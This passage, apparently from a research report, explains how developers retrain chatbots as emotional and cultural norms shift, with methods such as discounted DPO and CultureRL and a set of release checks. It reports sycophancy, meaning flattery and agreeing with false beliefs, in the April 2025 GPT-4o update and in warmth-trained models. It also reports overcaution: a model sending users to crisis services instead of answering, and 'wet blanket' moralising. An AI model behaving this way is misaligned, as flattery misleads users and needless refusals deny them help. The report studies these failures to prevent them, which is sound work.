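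The developer needs new replies to old messages, because raters can't choose a reply that isn't in the old pairs. For example, mourners may now expect a question about the person who died, but raters can't favor such a question if neither old reply includes one. The developer also needs to add situations that the old data lacks, such as a user grieving for a discontinued chatbot.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper from Meta, gives a similar example. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular reply saying that healing takes time. If the model that writes the candidate replies never produces the religious one, researchers can't learn from the comparisons that anyone wants it.

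One study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four replies to each. Three of the replies expressed contrasting or balanced values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their replies clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

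Generating more replies in the usual way did little to help. When models wrote four independent replies to a prompt, on average, 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. Asking a model for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

The variety of the replies also affected what models could learn. The researchers tried to train Llama models to favour particular values, using DPO and other methods. With independently written replies, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the originals only about half the time, which is close to chance. With deliberately varied replies, they did so roughly 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that variety helps models learn a preference, but it doesn't show what people prefer, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies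 and judged the results.

Meta used the same technique to collect its Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how much people disagree about the same replies. Raters also explained 44% of their choices, which can help show whether they preferred a reply for its warmth or its brevity. The paper compares preferences between countries but not over time, though the dataset could serve as a baseline if someone showed the same replies to new raters in a few years.

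### Giving older comparisons less weight

A model that learns equally from old and new comparisons learns an average of the old norm and the new one. Suppose a developer collects the same number of comparisons every month for two years. In the first 12 months, 70% of raters prefer an effusive reply to a restrained one. In the next 12 months, only 40% do. With equal weighting, the effusive reply wins 55% of the comparisons, so the model learns to favour it even though most raters now prefer the restrained one.

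The developer could instead multiply each comparison's weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every month of its age. The older year then counts γ^12 times as much as the newer one, and the weighted preference for the effusive reply is

(40% + γ^12 · 70%) / (1 + γ^12)

The values in the table's last column come from the earlier formula for the optimum of preference training, assuming a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either reply.

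| Monthly factor γ | Weight of the older year | Weighted preference for the effusive reply | Effusive replies at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weighting) | 1 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 50.5% | 55% |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 46.6% | 20% |

The preference reverses when the factor falls below about 0.944. Training can amplify a small majority, so choosing a factor of 0.90 instead of 0.95 could noticeably change the chatbot's manner.

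Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this discount into DPO and called the result non-stationary DPO. Its loss is

L = Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(β log[π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)])

Here T is the current time step and t is the step when the rater made the choice. Comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1. If γ is 1, the formula is ordinary DPO.

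A sliding window is a simpler alternative that ignores all comparisons made before a cutoff. In the example, a 12-month window gives 40%, which matches the current preference, while an 18-month window gives 50%. A window therefore works well if the developer knows when the norm changed. But it also discards older comparisons about norms that have stayed the same.

Son and colleagues first compared the methods on artificial data. Preferences stayed fixed for 33 time steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. Ordinary DPO was worst at predicting the final preferences. The discount and the sliding window reached about the same accuracy, but the discount needed fewer training steps, even when the window had the ideal length.

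They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one experiment, they took survey questions about global issues and shifted the answers over 100 time steps from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference. In other experiments, one reward model's preferences replaced another's partway through the data. Non-stationary DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most comparisons. When preferences stayed the same, the two methods performed equally well.

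None of these changes happened to real people over time. The survey experiment even relabels a difference between countries as a difference between dates. It fairly tests whether the discount works on shifting data, but it can't show how norms shift or how often a developer would benefit.

The researchers also knew when each change occurred, and in one set of experiments they used this to choose γ. Their formula gives a γ of about 0.91 for a switch at step 50 of 100, and about 0.77 for a switch at step 80. A developer would have to estimate the date of a change from repeated surveys.

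Son and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the method's error for a simplified kind of model, assuming a known limit on how much preferences change. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard bounds for stable preferences shrink with the square root, so halving them takes four times as much.

Discounting also makes estimates noisier, because the older comparisons contribute less. The effective number of comparisons is

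(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose raters judge ten pairs a month about miscarriage, or 240 in two years. Multiplying a pair's weight by 0.90 for each month of its age reduces the effective number of pairs to about 162, and multiplying by 0.5 reduces it to 30. If raters split evenly, the margin of error grows from about 6 percentage points to 8 with a factor of 0.90 and 18 with a factor of 0.5. A factor that suits a common situation may therefore leave too few effective pairs for a rare one.

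Discounting older data can also weaken norms that still hold. Suppose the developer collected 200 comparisons about consoling the parents of a stillborn child in the first month, and never asked again. With a factor of 0.90, each now has a weight of 0.9^23, or about 0.09, so together they count as much as 18 new ones. The 200 comparisons still favor the same responses, but newer data on other subjects now has far more influence on the model. Asking about a sample of old items again every year would provide recent data for norms that still hold.

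The discount can also treat a difference between cultures as a change over time. In the example of effusive replies, raters in one country might have judged the first year's pairs and raters in another country the second year's. If 70% and 40% are the two countries' stable preferences, discounting would replace one country's norm with the other's even though neither had changed. Developers should apply the discount within each community and set each community's share of the total weight separately, so that the share doesn't depend on when its raters worked.

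Later work has taken up time-dependent weights, but mostly for other purposes. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds time decay to preference training so that a model can keep up with changes during a conversation rather than over years. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) cites the exponential discount as a way to handle drift, among other improvements to DPO.

### Keeping norms that still hold

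Models can lose old abilities as they learn new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of training a fairly small language model on a series of language tasks. The simplest method kept updating the same small set of added weights, and performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40 points from its peak. A method that kept the updates for different tasks apart reduced the loss to 9 points. These results show that the training method affects how much a model forgets, but they don't predict how many emotional norms a model would lose.

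Continual alignment is repeated preference training that tries to avoid such losses. In words, the objective that Chen and colleagues give is to minimise

misfit to the new comparisons + λ · distance from earlier behaviour − μ · use of remembered preferences

The second part, the retention term, penalises the model for departing from what it learned in earlier rounds, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The third part is optional and uses stored records of earlier preferences. COPR, for example, derives targets from earlier rounds and keeps the new model close to them. CPPO adjusts the weights in reinforcement learning to balance improvement against stability.

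A retention term protects outdated norms along with valid ones. Suppose the old model writes the effusive reply 70% of the time, while 40% of the new comparisons favour it. If training fits the model's probabilities directly to the comparisons, and the retention term is the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, the best compromise is

(40% + λ · 70%) / (1 + λ)

Setting λ to 1 gives 55%, the same as mixing old and new data equally. Setting it to 0.28 gives 46.6%, the same as a monthly discount of 0.90. A developer who wants to change the model's enthusiasm but keep its way of consoling bereaved parents would need a smaller λ for enthusiasm than for consolation.

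Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction between *alignment forgetting*, in which a good behaviour deteriorates, and *alignment conflict*, in which two current norms are incompatible. They find that most methods address only forgetting, and that no dedicated benchmark tests conflicts between norms. One of their suggestions is to keep safety constraints in frozen parts of a model and put changeable preferences in adapters, which are small sets of added weights. If that worked, a developer could revise how a chatbot responds to good news without retraining its response to suicidal thoughts.

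### Following or predicting changes in values

A developer can only train on preferences that people have already expressed, so even a regularly updated model will be somewhat behind current ones. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for methods that follow changing values or try to predict them. They trained two sizes of Llama 3 on texts from each of nine centuries, the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models that stand in for the people of each period. They convert each model's answers to 5,104 questions about morality and worldview into 19 numbers, so they can measure how similar two models' values are.

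There are three tasks:

- In Follow, the AI system receives preferences from one century after another and has to match each in turn.
- In Predict, it receives the same preferences but also gains credit for matching later centuries.
- In Coevolve, the system's outputs also train the model that stands in for people, so each influences the other. The score depends on how closely the simulated people's values match those of the actual later centuries.

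*Lifelong* methods repeat ordinary preference training for each century, either continuing from the last model or starting over. *Extrapolative* methods extend the trend in past preferences and train on the forecast. For example, if support for a reply fell from 70% to 55% in one step, a straight-line forecast would have it fall another 15 points to 40% in the next.

The table gives the best score for each kind of method. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a task.

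| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | Failed | 36.5 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | Failed | 39.0 |

With DPO, following current preferences worked best even on Predict, though the differences were small. With RLHF, extrapolation helped on the first two tasks, but on Coevolve it damaged the model's ability to follow instructions so badly that Qiu and colleagues could not score it. They call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

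The results are also hard to apply to a chatbot that stays in service for two years. Each step covers a century, almost all the texts are in English, and the historical models reflect the values of their periods only to a limited extent. Predict and Coevolve reward later values just for being later, but a developer would still have to decide whether a newer norm is worth adopting.

Forecasting could also overestimate how far emotional norms have changed. In the surveys of 22 societies, crying became about half a step more acceptable in two decades. A model trained on a straight-line forecast would treat crying as more acceptable still, even if the change had already stopped. Training on the latest ratings would at least keep the model close to what people have said.

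### Adapters trained on dated posts

Dated preference data is scarce, but dated social media posts are plentiful. For *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) collected posts by 21,576 British Twitter users from November 2019 to June 2020, an average of about 385,000 a week. They trained a separate adapter for each of the 35 weeks on top of an unchanged Llama 3 base model. Each adapter learned only to predict the text of that week's tweets.

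The researchers then gave the model a question about how people have felt in the past week, taken from a weekly survey by the polling company YouGov. They switched on one adapter at a time and recorded the probabilities of answers such as "happy" and "scared". YouGov's results came from around 2,000 British adults each week.

The model's answers rose and fell with the survey for several emotions, including fear, sadness, happiness, frustration and boredom. Fear peaked in both when the government announced the first COVID-19 lockdown in March 2020. For optimism, however, the model's answers tended to rise when the survey's fell. The model also produced a second peak in fear around the start of June that the survey didn't show. A conventional emotion classifier found the same peak in the tweets, so the peak probably came from who was posting or how they expressed themselves.

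In a separate check, Ahnert and colleagues trained adapters on mixtures of happy and sad tweets. The probability of answering "happy" rose almost linearly with the share of happy tweets, which is good evidence that the adapters absorb emotional content from their training text. The comparison with YouGov, however, shows when fear rose but not how many people were afraid, because correlation ignores the overall level.

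The adapters also measured reported feelings, not emotional norms. Fear can double in a month without any change in how people want a friend to respond to it. The researchers also did not test whether the adapters changed an assistant's replies. Developers may find weekly adapters more useful for deciding when to survey people again than for updating a chatbot.

### Retraining for other cultures

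Methods for cultural mismatch have the advantage that researchers can test them on existing differences between countries. In *CultureRL*, one of the more developed examples, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) began with 62 World Values Survey questions whose majority answers differed between countries. They turned each country's majority answers into statements of its norms and grouped these by topic, such as religion, gender roles and work.

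During training, a small Qwen model answered questions while the researchers' software looked up the relevant norms for the target country. GPT-4o mini then gave each answer a reinforcement-learning reward of +1 if it supported at least one norm, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive. The method needs no example answers. GPT-4o mini agreed with human labels on 81% of 101 sampled answers about Chinese norms.

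The researchers tested nine countries, from Bangladesh and Iraq to Germany and the United States. They measured how similar the model's answers were to each country's survey results, where 100 is a perfect match. These are the averages when one model trained on all nine countries:

| Model | Countries with fewer language resources | Countries with more language resources |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 71.7 | 73.1 |
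| Trained on example answers | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| CultureRL | 82.6 | 82.9 |

The norms and this test came from the same survey, so some improvement was to be expected. On a different cultural questionnaire and on detecting offensive or harmful text, CultureRL also did better than training on example answers in most comparisons. GPT-4o usually chose CultureRL's open-ended answers as well, but it judged them against the same norm statements. These tests didn't measure what people in the nine countries thought of the replies.

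One of the paper's examples suggests that CultureRL can make emotional replies worse for some users. A user asks whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for relatives' care or funerals. The version trained on example answers for Iraq replies that it is understandable to feel conflicted. The CultureRL version answers yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture, and doesn't acknowledge the conflict. Its answer may fit the majority view in Iraq better, but it could hurt a person who has left an abusive family, and rewarding only majority norms doesn't train a model to allow for that person.

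Correcting a model for one group can also make it worse for another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10, answering as people of different ages, sexes and education levels from China, Slovakia and the United States. They compared each model's answers with those of real survey respondents, then trained the model on the most common answers that its five worst-matched groups gave to other, non-religious questions.

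For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, the five worst-matched groups were all American. Training on 1,180 examples took less than 15 minutes and reduced the error for these groups by an average of 16.8%. The error for Slovak groups also fell, by about 10%, but the error for Chinese groups rose by an average of 50%. After the training, the five worst-matched groups all consisted of older Chinese people.

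This is probably because the adapter raised the model's answers for almost everyone. That helped with Americans and Slovaks, many of whom consider God important, but not with the Chinese respondents, most of whom do not. A test that combined all the groups outside the training data found no significant harm, because the Slovak improvements partly offset the Chinese losses. With Qwen3, a smaller Chinese model, the same method increased error by about 14% even for the Chinese groups it was meant to help.

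The study covers one question about religion, not emotion. Still, a developer who trains a chatbot to be more effusive for one country could easily make it more effusive everywhere. To guard against this, the developer could use the adapter only for the community it was trained for, which requires knowing who the user is. The developer could also train one model on several communities together. CultureRL's combined model moved closer to the survey results of all nine countries, although the researchers didn't test it on countries outside the training data.

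### Evidence from real changes

None of these studies tested its method on a real change in emotional norms. Son and colleagues simulated the changes, *ProgressGym* used models of past centuries, and the cultural studies compared countries at a single point in time. The adapters trained on tweets followed a real change in emotions, but not in norms.

Keswani and colleagues come closest to testing models on people who really changed their answers. In their study of kidney allocation, they trained several kinds of model on participants' choices, including one that works much like DPO. All the models made significantly more errors for people whose answers were unstable. They also trained a model on each person's choices from one session and tested it on later sessions, to see whether errors increased over time. For models trained on the second session, the increase fell just short of statistical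 significance (p = 0.06). The sessions took place within two weeks and concerned a moral decision, so even a clear increase would have been weak evidence about emotional norms over years.

Community Alignment could provide the older preferences for a better test. Researchers could ask new raters in the same five countries to judge the original replies to the emotional prompts. They could then train one model on all the comparisons weighted equally, one on all of them with the older ones discounted, and one on the new comparisons alone, and see which best predicted choices left out of the training data. If few norms had changed, equal weighting should do best, because it makes the fullest use of the data. The researchers should report results separately for changed and unchanged norms in each country, since a method could improve predictions for the changed norms at the expense of the unchanged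 ones.

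## Checking an updated model before and after release

Suppose a developer has retrained its chatbot to ask mourners about the person who died. The new model might ask only when a message resembles the training data, or it might ask users who just want help wording a funeral notice. It might also have become worse at answering medical questions. To check for these problems, the developer gives the old and new models the same messages and compares their replies.

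### Six checks and the results that stop a release

| Check | What the developer compares | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Replies to unfamiliar kinds of message about a death | People in the intended community don't clearly prefer the new replies |
| Other norms | Replies to anger, good news, miscarriage and so on | Approval in any one area may have fallen by more than 3 points |
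| Accuracy | Answers to factual and medical questions | Errors may have risen by more than 2 points |
| False beliefs | Answers when the user also states a wrong belief | Agreement with wrong beliefs may have risen by more than 2 points |
| Stereotyping | Replies to messages that differ only in the user's nationality, religion or gender | The new model more often assumes feelings or customs that a user in any group didn't mention |
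| Variety | Replies to mourners who want different things | Those mourners now get much the same reply |

The numerical limits are examples. A developer should set its own before seeing any results, because failures are easy to explain away afterwards.

"May have risen" means that the margin of error extends past the limit. Suppose both models answer the same 500 questions. The new model gets 15 wrong that the old one got right, and 10 right that the old one got wrong. Errors have risen by 5 in 500, or 1 point, with a margin of

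1.96 × √(15 + 10) / 500 ≈ 2 points

The true rise could be as high as 3 points, so the model fails. If the rates were the same on 4,000 questions, the margin would shrink to 0.7 points and the model would pass. So a small test that finds no significant harm is not enough.

For the first check, the test messages should differ from the training data in more than wording. If the training data covered the deaths of parents and spouses, the test could include the death of a colleague or a dog, or a message from a woman who never mentions a death but writes that she still lays two places for dinner. The judges should belong to the community the update is for, but they should not have supplied the training comparisons or know which model wrote which reply. If they choose the updated model's reply in 160 of 300 comparisons, that is 53%, give or take about 6 points, which is not good evidence of an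 improvement.

The second check covers norms that the developer did not intend to change. Scenes from the Feeling Rules Atlas could serve as some of the test items, though they test a model's judgments rather than its replies. Each area needs a separate result because averages can hide damage, as they did with the retrained Bielik model.

The developer should also test for both flattery and excessive negativity, because a test for flattery alone would miss an increase in negativity. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

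### Warmth, accuracy and false beliefs

Training that is meant to change only a model's tone can also make its answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies more warmly. They told GPT-4o to use caring language that validates the user's feelings and to keep the facts the same (the instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025). They then trained each model on the rewritten replies as example answers.

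| Test | Subject | Average rise in errors |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase reaches that range only when the user expresses sadness or a false belief. The warm models' average error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the question included a sad remark, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief.

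Some standard tests would have missed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

To check whether any retraining on these conversations would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the replies that were concise, direct and emotionally neutral. Changes in the error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the test conditions. This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered, but a direct style might itself improve accuracy and so hide some damage from the retraining.

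Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, a reply from October 2026, added the missing comparison. They trained three models of about eight billion parameters on a larger set of conversations from the same source. One version of each model learned from the original replies, with no change of tone, and another from warm rewrites. These are the changes in score, in percentage points, with the unchanged tone first and the warm tone second:

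| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −14, +2 | +1, −3 | −27, −23 |
| Common falsehoods | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| General knowledge | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| Medicine | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |

Retraining without the warm tone often did as much damage as retraining with it. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, which consist mainly of single questions. The warm tone seems to have somewhat worsened the loss of general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, but not in DeepSeek.

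The reply is less convincing on false beliefs. In its sycophancy test, all three original models already gave the agreeable answer more than 93% of the time, so warmth could hardly make them worse. Its questions on medicine and common falsehoods were also multiple choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues scored free-form answers, which give a model more room to soften a correction.

Shi and colleagues also tested matching tone to the domain. They built two versions of a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where a model might be tempted to agree with a mistaken user, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Both versions caused much less damage than the general conversations had.

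Uniform warmth still lowered Llama's honesty score from 50% to 27% on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. The suited tone lowered it only to 42%, and it also did better than uniform warmth on this test in the other two models. But it wasn't better at everything, and Llama's score for writing code fell from 43% to 32%.

Prompts for warmth affected different models differently. The same general prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's score for general knowledge from 73% to 62%, but raised Llama's score for school mathematics from 39% to 65%. It also halved Llama's score for medical reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that prompts had smaller and less consistent effects than training. A developer who moves a tested prompt to a new model therefore has to test it again.

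Together, the two studies show that updating a model's manner can make it less accurate, and that warmth doesn't explain every loss of accuracy. It remains unclear how much warmth contributes, because the comparison with a cold tone used larger models and the comparison with an unchanged tone used small ones, which may lose more accuracy from any retraining. Both studies also relied mainly on training with example answers, so they provide little evidence about preference training.

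A developer can stop a release without knowing what caused the errors, but must know the cause to repair the model. To help find it, the developer can train another copy on the same messages with their tone unchanged. If that copy makes the same errors, the developer should change the training messages or the method. If only the warm copy makes them, the tone is the more likely cause.

For the fourth check, each question should come in four forms: plain, with sadness, with a wrong belief, and with both. In the last form, a grieving son might write, "My father would still be alive if I hadn't let him have a flu jab." A good reply can be gentle about his guilt without agreeing that the vaccine killed his father. Excessive caution is also a failure. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes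 pointed users to crisis services instead of answering.

### Stereotyping and variety

The fifth check looks for stereotyped assumptions that nothing in the user's message supports, such as consoling a Chinese user for shame they haven't expressed. Replies to a German and a Mexican mourner can differ without stereotyping either, since the developer may have adapted the model on purpose. People from the groups concerned should read the replies, because outsiders may not recognise a false assumption.

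To measure variety, the developer can apply the effective number from the study of social emotions to the ways a model opens a condolence. If the old model uses four openings 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the effective number is 3.6. If the new model uses one opening 85% of the time and two others 10% and 5% of the time, the number falls to 1.7.

An update meant to make the model ask a particular question more often is expected to make its replies somewhat less varied. The loss of variety is a reason to stop the update if a user who wants practical help, one who asks for no questions and one who wants to joke about her father all get the same reply. This is a risk because preference training can amplify small majorities among raters.

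### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Recent feedback from users can make a model's emotional manner worse even when people's norms haven't changed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

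The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about a reply at the time. A man who is furious with his brother may like being told he is right, then a week later regret acting on it. Neither account reports a test with the new reward removed, so it is uncertain how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy.

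Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but small effects can add up. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward, and three changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.4. The honest reply still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 after all three. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the optimal model writes the flattering one e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7, times as often as the honest one. Developers therefore need to run the checks on the final combined model.

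OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive response from users. The trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because, much like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the replies.

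By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's personality or behaviour, even when the metrics look good. In October it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It also published a comparison of the August and October versions of its default model.

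### The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5

Users may also object to an update because they miss the previous model's manner. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

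Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 posts in Japanese with 76 in English from the first 48 hours. Emotional attachment, such as calling the model a trusted partner, appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts included more insults, criticism of the platform, and jokes. Naito suggests the difference arises because people in Japan tend to see themselves more in terms of their relationships, but did not test this explanation. The coding may also have widened the gap, because Naito put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese.

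Posts like these can't show how many users objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other practical purposes. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts over eight months, but all of them used the protest's own hashtag.

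The people who complain may also use chatbots differently from other users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found emotional engagement in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 on one Reddit forum, compared with about 1.8% of ChatGPT use overall. OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even a small share could be many people.

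Users who complain about a new model can also be wrong about what changed. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Average empathy scores were almost the same for all three models, at 8.7 to 8.8 out of 10. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the score for recognizing crises rose from 8.4 to 9.2, while the score for giving safe advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3.

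This result doesn't prove that users imagined the loss of warmth, because the system prompt told every model to "be warm", which may have hidden differences in their default manner. The researchers also used their own automated scoring product and tested a smaller model than the full GPT-5.

Users' reactions to an update can change within months. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,063 Reddit posts and found a backlash around GPT-5, followed by a recovery with GPT-5.1. A developer who judged an update only by its first week might reverse a change that users would later have accepted.

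Users may want the old model's manner back because it is familiar, so their requests alone aren't evidence that the new manner violates anyone's norms. To find out which is the reason, a developer could show both models' replies, unlabelled, to existing users and to people from the same community who have never used the chatbot. If only the existing users prefer the old replies, familiarity is the likelier reason. Keeping both versions available for a short time, as Naito recommends, may then help more than retraining the model again.

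### When to test again

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version, system prompt or rule for switching models | Run all six checks before release, then check live replies after a week and again after three months |
| New country or language | Run all six checks with people who live there or speak the language, and keep their judgments as a baseline |
| Measured change in people's judgments | Compare the current model with the new judgments, and decide whether it should follow them |

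New model versions will probably trigger most of the tests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's everyday models between January 22 and May 28, 2026, the first of which changed only the system prompt. The everyday norms in the 22-society survey changed far more slowly.

Testers also need to know which model they are testing. Wu notes that since September 2025 ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Outsiders can't repeat their tests on the updated GPT-4o that ChatGPT had used, because OpenAI removed developers' access to it in February 2026. By August, the most recent dated copy available was from November 2024.

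A first test in a new country can reveal only cultural mismatch. The developer needs the repeated-panel test to detect an outdated model. Running it once a year is probably enough for most norms, with an extra round if other surveys suggest a sudden change. If people's judgments have moved by more than the margin of error and the developer decides to follow them, the updated model has to pass all six checks before release.
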